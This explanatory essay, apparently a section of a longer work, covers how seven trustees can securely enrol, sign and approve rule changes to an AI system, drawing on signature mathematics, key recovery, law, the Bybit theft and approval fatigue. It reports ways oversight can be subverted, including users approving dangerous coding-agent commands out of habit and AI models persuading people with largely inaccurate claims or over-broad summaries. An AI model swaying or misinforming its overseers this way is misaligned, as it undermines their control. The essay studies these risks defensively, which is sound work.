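CPO Magazine reports that Clorox is seeking $380 million, including $49 million for repairing the damage. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it reasonably performed. In its suit, Clorox faults the help desk staff for not asking for an employee number or a manager's name, but those questions would have offered little protection, since an intruder can often find both answers in advance.

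A weak recovery process can undo a strong enrolment. Suppose an impostor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through enrolment in person and a 1 in 20 chance of persuading a help desk. A forger who has four real approvals and tries to take over each of the other three trustees' accounts would have a 0.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once through enrolment and a 14 percent chance through the help desk.

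The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describes the parts of a sounder procedure. The provider should treat a lost key as stolen and disable it promptly. A user with another key can log in with it and add a replacement, so NIST wants providers to encourage users to keep at least two. A user with no working key can combine two recovery codes from different sources, such as one printed at enrolment and one sent to a trusted friend, or can repeat the identity proofing. The provider must then notify the user of the recovery.

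Under these NIST rules, a user who enrolled at IAL2 and has the strongest type of key can still recover the account with a printed code and a text message. A thief who finds the printout and takes over the phone number can therefore take over the account without the key. Only users enrolled at IAL3 with such a key must match the biometric sample from their first enrolment. An organization with more at stake can require that match from everyone. It can also let the help desk open a recovery case but not complete one, and freeze the user's contact details until the case is closed.

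Some services limit account recovery. According to IDPro, a Reddit user who has lost the password, the backup codes and every enrolled device loses the account permanently. This policy stops impostors, but it would be risky for the trustees, because three permanent losses would make any further change impossible.

### Enrolling the seven trustees

Suppose an outside body has appointed the seven trustees, and a registrar independent of them and of the administrator enrols them. A passport can show that a woman is called Maria Rossi, but not that she is the Maria Rossi the outside body chose. The appointment document should therefore include her date of birth, and her witnesses should know her from the work that led to her appointment.

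Each trustee comes in person with a chip passport and two witnesses who have known her for at least five years. Trustees may not vouch for one another, and no witness may vouch for more than one trustee, so the seven trustees need fourteen witnesses. The registrar checks the witnesses' identities as carefully as the trustee's and questions each witness separately. The witnesses' signed statements go on file with the trustee's photograph and fingerprints.

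Before she leaves the room, the trustee receives two small devices, each of which creates a private key and never releases it. She uses each device to sign a fresh random number while the registrar watches, which shows that her devices match the public keys going on the list. She will carry one and keep the other in a bank vault. Once all seven trustees have enrolled, each signs the full list of fourteen public keys and keeps a copy, so that nobody can replace an entry without being noticed. The administrator must count approvals by trustee rather than by key, because otherwise three trustees could produce six approvals.

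### Replacing the seventh trustee's key

When the seventh trustee loses the key she carries, she phones the registrar, who suspends it without further checks because a false report would do little harm while her other key still works. She then fetches the second device from the vault and uses it to sign a request naming a new public key. The registrar notifies her at every address on file, tells the other six trustees, and waits a week before adding the new key, so that she has time to object if a thief made the request.

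If she loses both keys, she must come back in person. The registrar compares her with the photograph and fingerprints from her first enrolment, checks her passport again and calls in at least one of her original witnesses. A second registrar, from another organization, must also agree, so that one corrupt registrar can't give her seat to someone else.

The six other trustees can object to the new key but cannot approve it. If four of them could approve it, four trustees who wanted a change could declare her keys lost, give her seat to an ally and obtain the fifth approval they need. Requiring five of the six would prevent this, because five trustees can pass a change without her seat. But those five could still take her seat, and they would then still have the five votes they need if one of them later changed sides.

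Objections need a limit too, or the other six could shut her out by objecting forever. An objection might delay the new key for two weeks while the appointing body investigates. If she has died or refuses to appear, the recovery fails and her seat stays empty until that body fills it. Until then, a change needs approval from five of the remaining six. Even if she passes every check, she could lend her new key to a friend, and the administrator would then receive the friend's approvals although the registrar had enrolled the right person.

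## What a digital signature proves about its signer

The devices that the seven trustees received at enrolment can also sign rule changes. A signature is far harder to forge than a voice, and it applies only to the exact text signed. But it is evidence only that a particular key was used, so the administrator needs other evidence that the trustee made the signature.

### How signing and checking work

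Claus Schnorr published one of the simplest signature schemes in 1989, and several schemes in wide use today are closely related to it. Schnorr's scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime number p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. For example, 32 modulo 23 is 9.

Everyone knows p and a base number g. The powers of g, taken modulo p, repeat after q steps. The trustee's private key is a secret number x, and her public key is y = gˣ mod p. To sign a text, her device does three things:

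1. It picks a fresh secret number k, called a nonce, and computes r = gᵏ mod p.
2. It runs r and the text together through a hash function, which condenses any text into a number of fixed size and gives an unrelated number if a single character changes. The result, e, is called the challenge.
3. It computes s = k + ex mod q. The signature is the pair r and s.

The administrator recomputes e from r and the text that arrived, then checks whether

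gˢ = r · yᵉ (mod p).

A genuine signature passes because s = k + ex, so gˢ = gᵏ · (gˣ)ᵉ = r · yᵉ. The administrator can check this without knowing x. The device used x to compute s, but it also added the unknown k, so s alone does not reveal x.

This example uses numbers small enough to follow by hand, p = 23 and g = 2. Since 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, the powers of 2 repeat after q = 11 steps. The trustee's private key is 7, so her public key is 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. Her device picks the nonce 3 and gets r = 2³ = 8. If the hash gives the challenge 5, then s = 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11.

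The administrator now has the public key 13, the signature (8, 5) and the text. The left side of the check is 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. The right side is 8 × 13⁵. Since 13⁵ is 4 modulo 23, this reduces to 8 × 4 = 32, which is also 9, so the signature passes.

If someone changes the spending limit in the text from $10,000 to $100,000, the hash gives a different challenge, say 6. The right side is then 8 × 13⁶, which comes to 2 instead of 9, so the check fails. With only 11 possible challenges, about one altered text in 11 would pass by luck. Real schemes have so many possible challenges that this chance is negligible.

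A forger without the private key can find numbers that fit the equation by working backward. If he picks e = 2 and s = 4 and solves for r, he gets r = 2, and both sides equal 16. But the administrator computes the challenge e by hashing r and the text, and the forger can't force that hash to be 2. He can only keep trying other numbers until the hash matches, which is quick with these toy numbers but infeasible with real ones.

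The nonce must never repeat, because two signatures that share one reveal the private key. Suppose the trustee's device uses 3 again for a second text whose challenge is 6, so that s = 3 + 6 × 7 = 45, or 1 modulo 11. Anyone with both signatures can see that the challenge rose by 1 while s went from 5 to 1, a change of −4, or 7 modulo 11. With the same nonce, raising the challenge by 1 adds the private key to s, so the private key is 7. This mistake exposed a signing key for Sony's PlayStation 3 console in 2010, in a related scheme.

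### What a valid signature shows

Cryptographers judge a signature scheme by a definition that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest published in 1988. The definition assumes an attacker who knows the public key and can get signatures on as many texts of his choosing as he likes. He wins if he produces a valid signature on any other text, even a meaningless one. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

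If the scheme is secure and the signature passes, the administrator can conclude that the trustee's private key was used to sign this exact text. Under the definition, though, the "signer" is whatever can use the key, which need not be a person.

The signer may be the trustee, an assistant who knows her PIN, or malicious software on the laptop she plugs her signing device into. A device that never releases its private key stops a thief from copying the key, but it will still sign for anyone who holds the device and can unlock it. The signature also doesn't show that she read the text, or that her screen displayed the text the device signed. A trustee whose term has ended can still produce valid signatures until the administrator removes her public key from the list. The date in the text is weak evidence of when it was signed, because somebody typed it in.

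These gaps limit how strong the evidence can be. Suppose one forger in 500 can use a trustee's key, either by stealing her device and PIN or by infecting her laptop. An instruction from her is then at most 500 times as likely to carry a valid signature as one from a forger. Securing the device better would raise that limit, but a longer key would not, because these forgers can use the key without working it out.

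### The assumption underneath

The toy private key is easy to find. The powers of 2 modulo 23 begin 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, and the seventh is the public key, so the private key is 7. A real key is safe only if nobody can shorten this search enough to finish it.

Most newer systems use elliptic curves, where the device adds points on a curve instead of multiplying numbers. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point you get by adding a fixed starting point to itself d times. On the widely used curve P-256, d has about 78 digits. The toy attack works on real keys if d is small, as Helme (2026) showed in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*. eMudhra is a certificate authority, an organization that signs certificates stating which public key belongs to which name. Eight of its private keys were numbers below 256, including 4, 56 and 115. Helme used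 a laptop to recover all eight from the public certificates in less than a second.

Anyone could have computed those keys since April 2025, without stealing them. Their public keys also passed every format check, because the public key for d = 4 is a valid point on the curve. The trustees' registrar therefore can't tell from a public key whether the device chose its private key at random. The registrar can rule out the smallest private keys by trying them, but otherwise has to rely on whoever designed and tested the device.

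The best published general method for recovering a properly random P-256 private key from its public key takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years, though a faster method may exist.

Cryptographers have proofs about signatures, but the proofs are conditional. The proof for Schnorr's scheme uses the repeated nonce. If a program could forge signatures, we could run it until it produced one, then rewind it to the moment after it fixed r and give it a different challenge. If it succeeded again, we would have two signatures with the same r, and subtracting them would yield the private key, as in the toy example. Anyone with an efficient forging program could therefore also find private keys efficiently. The proof treats the hash function as if its outputs were perfectly random. Nobody has proved that finding private keys is hard.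 Hurst (2026) writes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that how hard these underlying problems are "remains an open question."

If the assumption were wrong and somebody found a method that needed 2⁸⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, the same machine would finish in two weeks. The key's owner would notice nothing, because the attacker would work entirely from her public key.

### The findings of December 2026

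AI models have now found weaknesses of this mathematical kind. On December 2, 2026, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It urged the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could compute private keys for all the schemes described above. In a joint statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat."

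Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws had always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics, and that the post-quantum standards are not affected. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret.

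In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) tried to work out the algorithm from the wording of the NSA's technical advisory. The advisory tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and for several other methods that mostly use numbers of around 256 bits. It still allows RSA, an older signature method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would need a big advance in quantum hardware to be a threat, and the agencies mentioned none.

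Ryan Hurst, who has worked on earlier cryptographic transitions, was less sure. The NSA's previous guidance already called for P-384 and for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same list whether or not there was a new attack. This is a good objection if the advisory is the only evidence.

Later events support Valsorda's reading. On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256 from March 15, 2027. The NSA's habits don't explain why a consumer browser would make this change within fifteen weeks. About one in four current website certificates comes from an authority with such a key, according to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026). On December 7, the New York Times reported that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography. Its sources said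 that Anthropic had known of it since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated it in November, as Tangermann (2026) relates in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. The sources are unnamed, but their account is consistent with Google's decision.

The flaw therefore probably concerns elliptic curves, with P-256 among those affected. Only a small group knows how much weaker the curve has become. An attack seems to be expensive, since the agencies see no widespread threat and Chrome will reject P-256 only in the keys of certificate authorities. An attacker could use one such key to vouch for any website, which would make the attack worth the expense. Hurst argues in *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026) that if the attack were cheap, Chrome would probably have blocked the curve everywhere.

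### Replacing the signing keys

Suppose the trustees' devices use P-256. Most of the precautions they took at enrolment would not help against this kind of attack. The chip in each device never releases the private key, but the attacker computes it from the public key. The spare device in the bank vault uses the same curve, so it would be vulnerable too. The rule that five trustees must approve would also give less protection. A thief would have to reach five devices in five places, but an attacker who can compute one private key can compute five with at most five times the computation, without going near a trustee.

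Expensive attacks are a threat mainly to valuable keys, and keys that can rewrite the rules of an AI system may well be worth the money. The trustees should therefore change them soon, even though an ordinary user can wait for the next software update. The main choices are these, with signature sizes from Hurst and advice from Valsorda:

| Type of key | Problem an attacker must solve | Size of a signature | Advice |
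|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Undoing a multiplication on an elliptic curve | 64 bytes | Replace |
| RSA | Factoring a very large number | 256 bytes with a 2,048-bit key | Stopgap, preferably with 3,072 bits |
| ML-DSA | Finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions | 3,309 bytes for the middle version | Move to this |

P-384 is another stopgap. ML-DSA is the post-quantum signature standard. Its large signatures are a burden for websites that send millions of them, but 3,309 bytes per signature is negligible for seven trustees.

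ML-DSA also depends on an unproved assumption. On November 30, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, one of which describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three support the security of lattice methods, and that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Still, Anthropic said publicly that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run (quoted in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Each trustee could guard against an unexpected break by signing every change with both ML-DSA and 3,072-bit RSA. The approval would be valid only if both signatures passed, so a forger would have to break both schemes.

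Even after the new keys are added to the list, a forger can keep using the old ones as long as the administrator's software accepts P-256 signatures. Valsorda makes the same point about certificates, where a system is safe only once it has stopped trusting every vulnerable key. The administrator has to delete all fourteen old public keys on a date everyone knows in advance.

A trustee can use one of her devices to request a new key, so a forger who can compute her private key can also sign a request for a post-quantum key in her name. The notices to her addresses and the week's wait might still expose the forgery, but the signature would no longer be good evidence that the request was hers. The trustees should instead return to the registrar in person with new devices to register their post-quantum keys. They will probably need new hardware anyway, since many small signing devices can't run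 ML-DSA. The NSA also warns that the signatures protecting a device's built-in software can be hard or impossible to change after purchase.

Other ways of checking identity also depend on P-256. American telephone carriers sign caller ID to vouch for the number, and Hurst found that 16 of the 19 top-level keys behind that system use the curve. If attackers could forge its signatures, they could make a call from a false number appear verified. Of the 24 current top-level keys behind digital driver's licenses in the United States, 21 also use P-256. A registrar who accepts such a license at enrolment relies on the issuer's key for as long as the license lasts.

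Official timetables are slower than Chrome's. According to Matishak and Martin, US agencies have until 2031 to move signatures in their most important systems and until 2035 to finish everything. Otto writes that a presidential order brought the final date forward to 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has kept to its existing plan, with the most important work due by the start of 2031. The companies that know most about the problem plan to finish sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027, and the internet company Cloudflare (2026) has moved its target from 2029 to 2027.

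### What happens to old signatures

If the administrator checked five signatures in 2024, when nobody could forge them, and installed the change, the approvals remain good even if the signature scheme is later broken, but this becomes difficult to show. Once forging is practical, anyone can forge a signature on a text dated 2024, and it will look exactly like one made that year. A forger could invent an old approval, and a trustee who regrets a real one could call it a forgery.

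The remedy is to prove that the signature existed before forging was practical. The administrator can gather every past change and its signatures into one archive, compute the archive's hash, and have a time-stamping service sign the hash and the date with a post-quantum key. A notary could also keep the hash on paper. If someone produces an approval dated 2024 in 2028, the administrator can look for it in the archive.

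Signatures have to be archived and time-stamped while forgeries are still unlikely, because a time stamp from 2028 proves only that the signature existed in 2028. Nobody outside the laboratories and the government knows how long forgeries will remain unlikely. Making the archive takes only a few hours, so there is little reason to wait for more information. EU law already provides for services that preserve signatures beyond the useful life of the technology that made them.

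### From the key to the person in law

Courts have to decide whether a digital signature binds a person, and the mathematics is only part of the evidence they need. Legislators have tried to address this by regulating the signing tools, specifying what each side must prove, or both.

Under Article 26 of the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, an "advanced" electronic signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory, be capable of identifying the signatory, reveal any later change to the signed data, and depend on signing data that the signatory can, "with a high level of confidence, use under his sole control." For a digital signature, the signing data is the private key.

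Under the article, sole control means that the signatory *can* keep everyone else away from the key. A signing arrangement may meet that standard even if she left her device and PIN with an assistant on the day in question. She also doesn't have to hold the key herself. Many European signing services keep customers' private keys on their own servers and use them when the customer logs in and confirms. Her control is then only as secure as the login, including the service's process for recovering lost passwords.

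A "qualified" signature is an advanced signature made with a certified device and backed by a certificate from a supervised provider. Article 25 gives it the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. But people can dispute handwritten signatures, and the regulation leaves the burden of proof in such disputes largely to national law.

When a document has a qualified signature, Italian law presumes that the holder of the signing device made it, and a holder who denies this must prove otherwise. The holder's burden is slightly lighter under German civil procedure, where they must present facts that raise serious doubt about whether the declaration was theirs. Without a qualified signature, the party relying on a document in Germany generally has to persuade the judge that it is genuine.

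Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, an electronic signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the ..." The party relying on the signature may show this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A strong cryptographic test is therefore good evidence of the act, but the party has to prove the act itself. The signature's effect also depends on the context and circumstances, so attributing it to a person doesn't settle whether that person was entitled to sign.

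The California case *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014) shows how relying on a signature can go wrong. Ernesto Ruiz sued his employer, a car dealer, over unpaid wages. The company replied that he had agreed to arbitrate disputes, and produced an agreement with his name, the words "electronic signature," a date and a time. Ruiz did not remember signing it. The company's business manager declared that he had, and that every employee logged in to the personnel system with a unique name and password.

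The company lost because it had the burden of proving that Ruiz signed the agreement, and the appeal court held that it had not done so. The court found that the company's manager had never explained how Ruiz's name came to be on the agreement, or shown that only someone using Ruiz's login could have put it there. The court did not find that anyone had forged the signature.

A digital signature would have filled part of that gap by tying the agreement to a particular key. The company would still have had to show that the key was Ruiz's and that others could not readily use it. If the personnel department had created the key and kept a copy, even a mathematically valid signature would not have made the company's case much stronger.

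Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, American law can make a business customer pay for a forged payment order without finding that the customer acted at all. The bank and the customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss, unless it proves that the forger did not get in through the customer's people or systems. The rule decides who should bear a loss and gives both sides a reason to take care. It would suit the trustees badly, because a bank can put money back, but treating a forged rule change as valid leaves the AI system following a rule that its trustees never approved.

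### The dispute over "non-repudiation"

Cryptography textbooks often say that a digital signature provides "non-repudiation", meaning that the signer cannot later deny having signed. Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli object in *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment* (2000) that people have always been able to repudiate a signature in court by arguing that it is a forgery or that someone obtained it by fraud or pressure. A court hears evidence and then decides whether such a denial succeeds. Treating non-repudiation as a property of an algorithm shifts the burden of proof onto the supposed signer, even though no legislator decided that it should.

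Cryptographers can reply that they mean something narrower, and in that sense the property is real. Suppose the trustee and the administrator shared one secret password for marking approvals as genuine. Either of them could make the mark, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the trustee had approved a change or the administrator had faked her approval. With a digital signature, the administrator holds only the public key and can't produce the trustee's signature. An auditor with the public key can check that a signature was made with her private key, without trusting either of them.

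McCullagh and Caelli are nevertheless right about the wider claim. The auditor can rule out fabrication by the administrator, but not a stolen device, an infected laptop or a threat against the signer. Since the findings of December 2026, a signer can also argue in defense that someone computed the private key. A court should probably give that argument little weight for an ordinary sale agreement signed before the announcements, because the attack seems expensive and few people could have known of it. The argument would deserve more weight for a signature worth many millions, especially if no independent time stamp shows that it was made before the autumn of 2026.

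The trustees can avoid most such disputes by raising questions early. If a trustee denies an approval before the administrator has installed the change, it doesn't matter whether her key was stolen or she changed her mind, because she may withdraw either way. The administrator cancels the approval, suspends the key until the registrar has seen her, and recounts the approvals. After installation the reason matters, because a trustee who could undo a change just by denying her signature would have a veto that the five-of-seven rule does not give her. The written rules should therefore state who must prove what after installation, and require the administrator to keep the signed text, time stamp and device records needed as proof.

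## Showing that the signer meant what was signed

On February 21, 2025, staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, used their own keys to approve what they thought was a transfer between two company wallets. The signatures were valid, but the signers' screens showed a different transaction from the one their devices signed, and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit stored ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a wallet that required at least three authorized signatures for every transaction. The signers used a website run by another company, Safe, and confirmed transactions on hardware wallets, which are small devices that hold a private key and have their own screens.

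The attackers got in through the website. Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* cites an investigation by the security firm Sygnia, which found that a Safe developer downloaded a fake stock-trading simulator on February 4. The attackers used it to steal the credentials for Safe's cloud servers. They worked on the servers during the developer's usual hours to avoid notice, and on February 19 they altered a script on the site.

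Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct from the altered script what happened when a signer approved the transfer:

1. The script checked whether this was a Bybit transaction. For everybody else, the site worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer intended.
3. It sent the attackers' transaction to the signing device instead.
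4. Once the signer had confirmed, it put the original transfer back and attached the new signature to it.
5. The next signer saw the original transfer on the site, and the script made the same swap again.

The attackers then had three valid signatures on their own transaction, which they submitted themselves. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum network that looked up its operating rules at a stored address. The transaction moved no money but replaced this address with that of the attackers' code, which let them empty the wallet. They took about 401,000 ether and some related tokens. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* puts the loss at $1.46 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives the rounded figure and attributes the theft to North Korea. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder,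 2025) reports that the malicious code was gone from Safe's site two minutes after the theft.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK reports that he saw the correct address on the site and did not check the data on his hardware wallet. Checking might not have helped. Rivas and colleagues show that some devices could display the transaction's fields, but the main clues were an unfamiliar address, a long string of digits and an operation code of 1 instead of 0. The attackers had named their function "transfer", and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with code 1 that January.

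An ordinary automated signature check could have caught the fraud after the first signature. Safe's server apparently accepted the original transfer with a signature that did not match it. Safe has since added the check.

### The signer sees a display

A signature exposes changes made to a text after signing, but not changes made before. If malicious software raises a spending limit from $10,000 to $100,000 on the way to a trustee's signing device, while her screen still shows $10,000, her signature on the higher limit will pass the administrator's check.

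Engineers call the goal "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object that nobody sees what they sign, because a key signs bits and a person sees one of many possible displays of those bits. They propose the more exact requirement that the signer's display and the recipient's display of a document have the same meaning, whenever and on whatever system the recipient opens it, though fonts and page breaks may differ.

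This requirement assumes that the display and the signing device receive the same document, but at Bybit they received different ones. A system can also meet the requirement and still mislead everyone. If the trustee and the administrator both use a faulty viewer that hides footnotes, their displays will match, but neither will have seen the footnote that removes the spending limit.

One remedy is a separate display that malicious software on the laptop cannot alter, such as the screen of the signing device. This works only if the signer looks at the display and can understand it, and a four-page rule change is hard to read on a screen the size of a postage stamp.

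Another is a readable summary. In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a shared format for describing transactions in plain language (Bruikman 2026, *Clear Signing*). Anyone can submit a description to a registry, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet's developers choose which reviewers to trust. Ledger's *Clear Signing* explains that decoding the function call is not enough, because a malicious program can contain deceptive labels for its own functions.

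The descriptions accompany the transaction but are not part of it, so Ethereum can support existing applications, but the signer has to rely on the registry and its reviewers. The trustees, by contrast, can include the summary in the document they sign. The summary could still be wrong, but nobody could swap it without invalidating the signature, and an auditor could later see what the trustees were shown.

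The trustee can also have a second computer recompute the hash of the text. If the result differs from the hash on the device's screen, the device has received a different text. A common type of hash has 64 characters, and people tend to compare only the first and last few. To match eight characters, a forger needs about 4.3 billion tries, each with a trivial change to the text, such as an extra space. At ten million tries a second, that takes about seven minutes. The trustee should therefore compare the whole hash, which is easier if both machines show it as 24 words from a list of 2,048.

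### What formalities are for

Even if a trustee's device signs exactly the text on her screen, she may have pressed the button by accident or without thinking. Courts faced a similar problem long before computers, when they had to decide which promises people meant to be binding.

In 1941, the American legal scholar Lon Fuller described three functions of formalities such as seals and written contracts. *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (Kennedy, 2000) summarizes them. A formality provides evidence that the parties agreed. It also makes people think before they commit themselves, which Fuller called "a check against inconsiderate action". Leszczynska quotes this phrase in asking whether online contracts still make people think first. The third function, which Fuller called channelling, is to give people a recognized way to bind themselves, so that everyone can tell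 a commitment from mere talk.

Pressing "approve" provides some evidence because it leaves a record. But it does little to make the trustee think, and it distinguishes commitment from talk only if she uses that button for nothing else. The trustee who cast a real vote while testing the software had no signal that the vote was real, because it looked the same as a test.

The philosopher J. L. Austin asked a related question in lectures he gave in 1955: when does saying something, such as "I promise" or "I name this ship", succeed in doing it? His conditions fit the trustees well:

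| Condition | Example of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is an accepted procedure with a known effect | A trustee sends a thumbs-up by text message, which the rules do not recognize | No approval |
| The people and circumstances are right | Her term ended last week | No approval |
| Everyone follows the procedure correctly and completely | She unlocks her device but never confirms | No approval |
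| She has the intentions the procedure calls for | She approves to please a colleague and hopes the change fails | A valid but insincere approval |
| She behaves accordingly afterward | She approves the change, then tries to obstruct it | A valid approval that she does not honor |

Austin's distinction between void and insincere acts is useful because an administrator cannot read minds. A trustee who secretly dislikes a change she has approved has still approved it, just as someone who makes a promise without meaning to keep it has still made a promise. But Austin set aside words spoken on a stage, which resemble the rehearsal vote, and acts done under duress or by mistake. His classification therefore does not cover the Bybit signers, and other rules have to cover them.

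### Why effort is evidence

An act that takes more effort is better evidence of intention because people seldom complete it by accident. Suppose 99 percent of trustees who mean to approve a change click the button, and 5 percent of those who don't mean to approve it click anyway. A trustee who means to approve is then about 20 times as likely to click as one who doesn't. Now suppose trustees must explain the change in writing and come back a week later to sign. Perhaps 90 percent of those who mean to approve would finish, and 0.1 percent of those who don't. A trustee who means to approve is then 900 times as likely to finish, though the procedure loses one intended approval in ten.

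The extra effort has to involve the content, or it becomes an empty ritual. A seal was once an impression in wax. Williston's *What Is A Seal* describes how courts came to accept a stuck-on wafer or a mark pressed into the paper. Many American states later accepted a handwritten or printed scrawl. *Instruments Requiring Seal At Common Law*, from an old American legal text, expresses doubt that writing one's name before a printed scrawl makes the signer more deliberate. Legislatures then reduced or abolished the seal's legal effect.

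Some experimental evidence suggests that how people sign matters. The Batten School's *Professor Chou Studies the Psychological Power of the Signature* reports that most electronic signatures gave people less sense of truth and obligation than handwritten ones, though a PIN with personal meaning worked almost as well. But Eileen Chou measured honesty rather than understanding, and a trustee can feel bound by a text she has misunderstood.

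Fuller also recognized that the circumstances may already serve the purpose of a formality. A trustee who first learns of a clause from a notification on her phone needs the procedure more than one who has negotiated it for three months, because the negotiator has had time to think and her notes are evidence of her view.

### Approval as a habit

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, provide unusually good data on routine approval because many ask permission before each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless.

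Anthropic therefore arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behavior the experiment was studying. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

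If people approve 97 percent of ordinary requests and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, they are only 1.1 times as likely to approve an ordinary request as a dangerous one. As evidence, their approval is about as weak as recognizing a voice that may be a clone. The comparison is rough because the 97 percent comes from real users and the 86.4 percent from testers, who had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated checker. Even so, the fall from 17 to 5 percent within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

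The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. Some of those rejections were surely about taste, but people seem to push back more when judging a whole proposal than when answering a stream of small requests. The trustees should therefore vote on a few complete changes a year, with no "approve" buttons for routine business. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to critical systems.

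### Pressure and incapacity

A trustee may understand a change and sign it only because a man in the room is threatening her son. A duress signal lets her warn others without alerting the man. Her signing device could accept a second PIN that shows the usual screens but makes the device sign with a different key. The administrator's public list would include that key among her others, and only she and the registrar would know that signatures made with it should not be counted.

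This works less well if the man knows about the scheme, because he can demand both PINs and threaten worse if anyone raises the alarm. She may also forget the second PIN under stress. Banks have considered similar codes for cash machines, but staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found in 2010 that no cash machine had ever used one. Voters face the same danger on a larger scale, since a buyer or bully may want proof of how they voted.

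A court may set aside a transaction for undue influence, a less overt form of pressure in which one person unfairly uses another's trust or dependence to bring the transaction about. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* in 2001, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered wives who had guaranteed their husbands' business debts. It required a solicitor to meet the wife without her husband, explain the documents and the risk in plain language, and make clear that she had a choice. The trustees could adopt a similar safeguard, since a private meeting would give a trustee a chance to say that her employer wants the change and has mentioned her next promotion.

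The signer may also lack the capacity to decide. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The law presumes capacity, and an unwise choice does not disprove it. A trustee with early dementia may understand a simple change on a good morning but not a complicated one that evening, and her signature would look the same both times.

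### Persuasion and misleading summaries

AI can also influence trustees without threatening anyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models that argued for a position, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and comparison groups showed how much opinions moved without persuasion.

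Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and choosing a better prompt made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive setup shifted people's opinions by about 16 points on average, largely by making many factual claims, about 30 percent of which were inaccurate. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

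These participants rated their opinions on a scale and were not responsible for any decision, so a trustee might be harder to persuade, but the models were also older than today's. The results suggest that waiting a week would weaken the effect of a persuasive conversation but not remove it. Checking the factual claims probably protects her more than waiting.

Persuasion alone should not invalidate an approval. Advocates have always tried to change minds, and a trustee who changes hers because an AI system gave her accurate information has made her own decision. If the information was false, she is in the same position as Molesini, the Fideuram chairman.

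A misleading summary can do the same damage with less effort. Suppose a trustee reads that a change "lets the system renew its software subscriptions", but the full clause lets it open new accounts of any kind. Such a summary could be an honest mistake. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested ten AI models in 2025 and found that their summaries of scientific work were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain overly broad conclusions. Newer models may do better, but losing a qualification is especially harmful in a rule, because the qualification may be the only safeguard.

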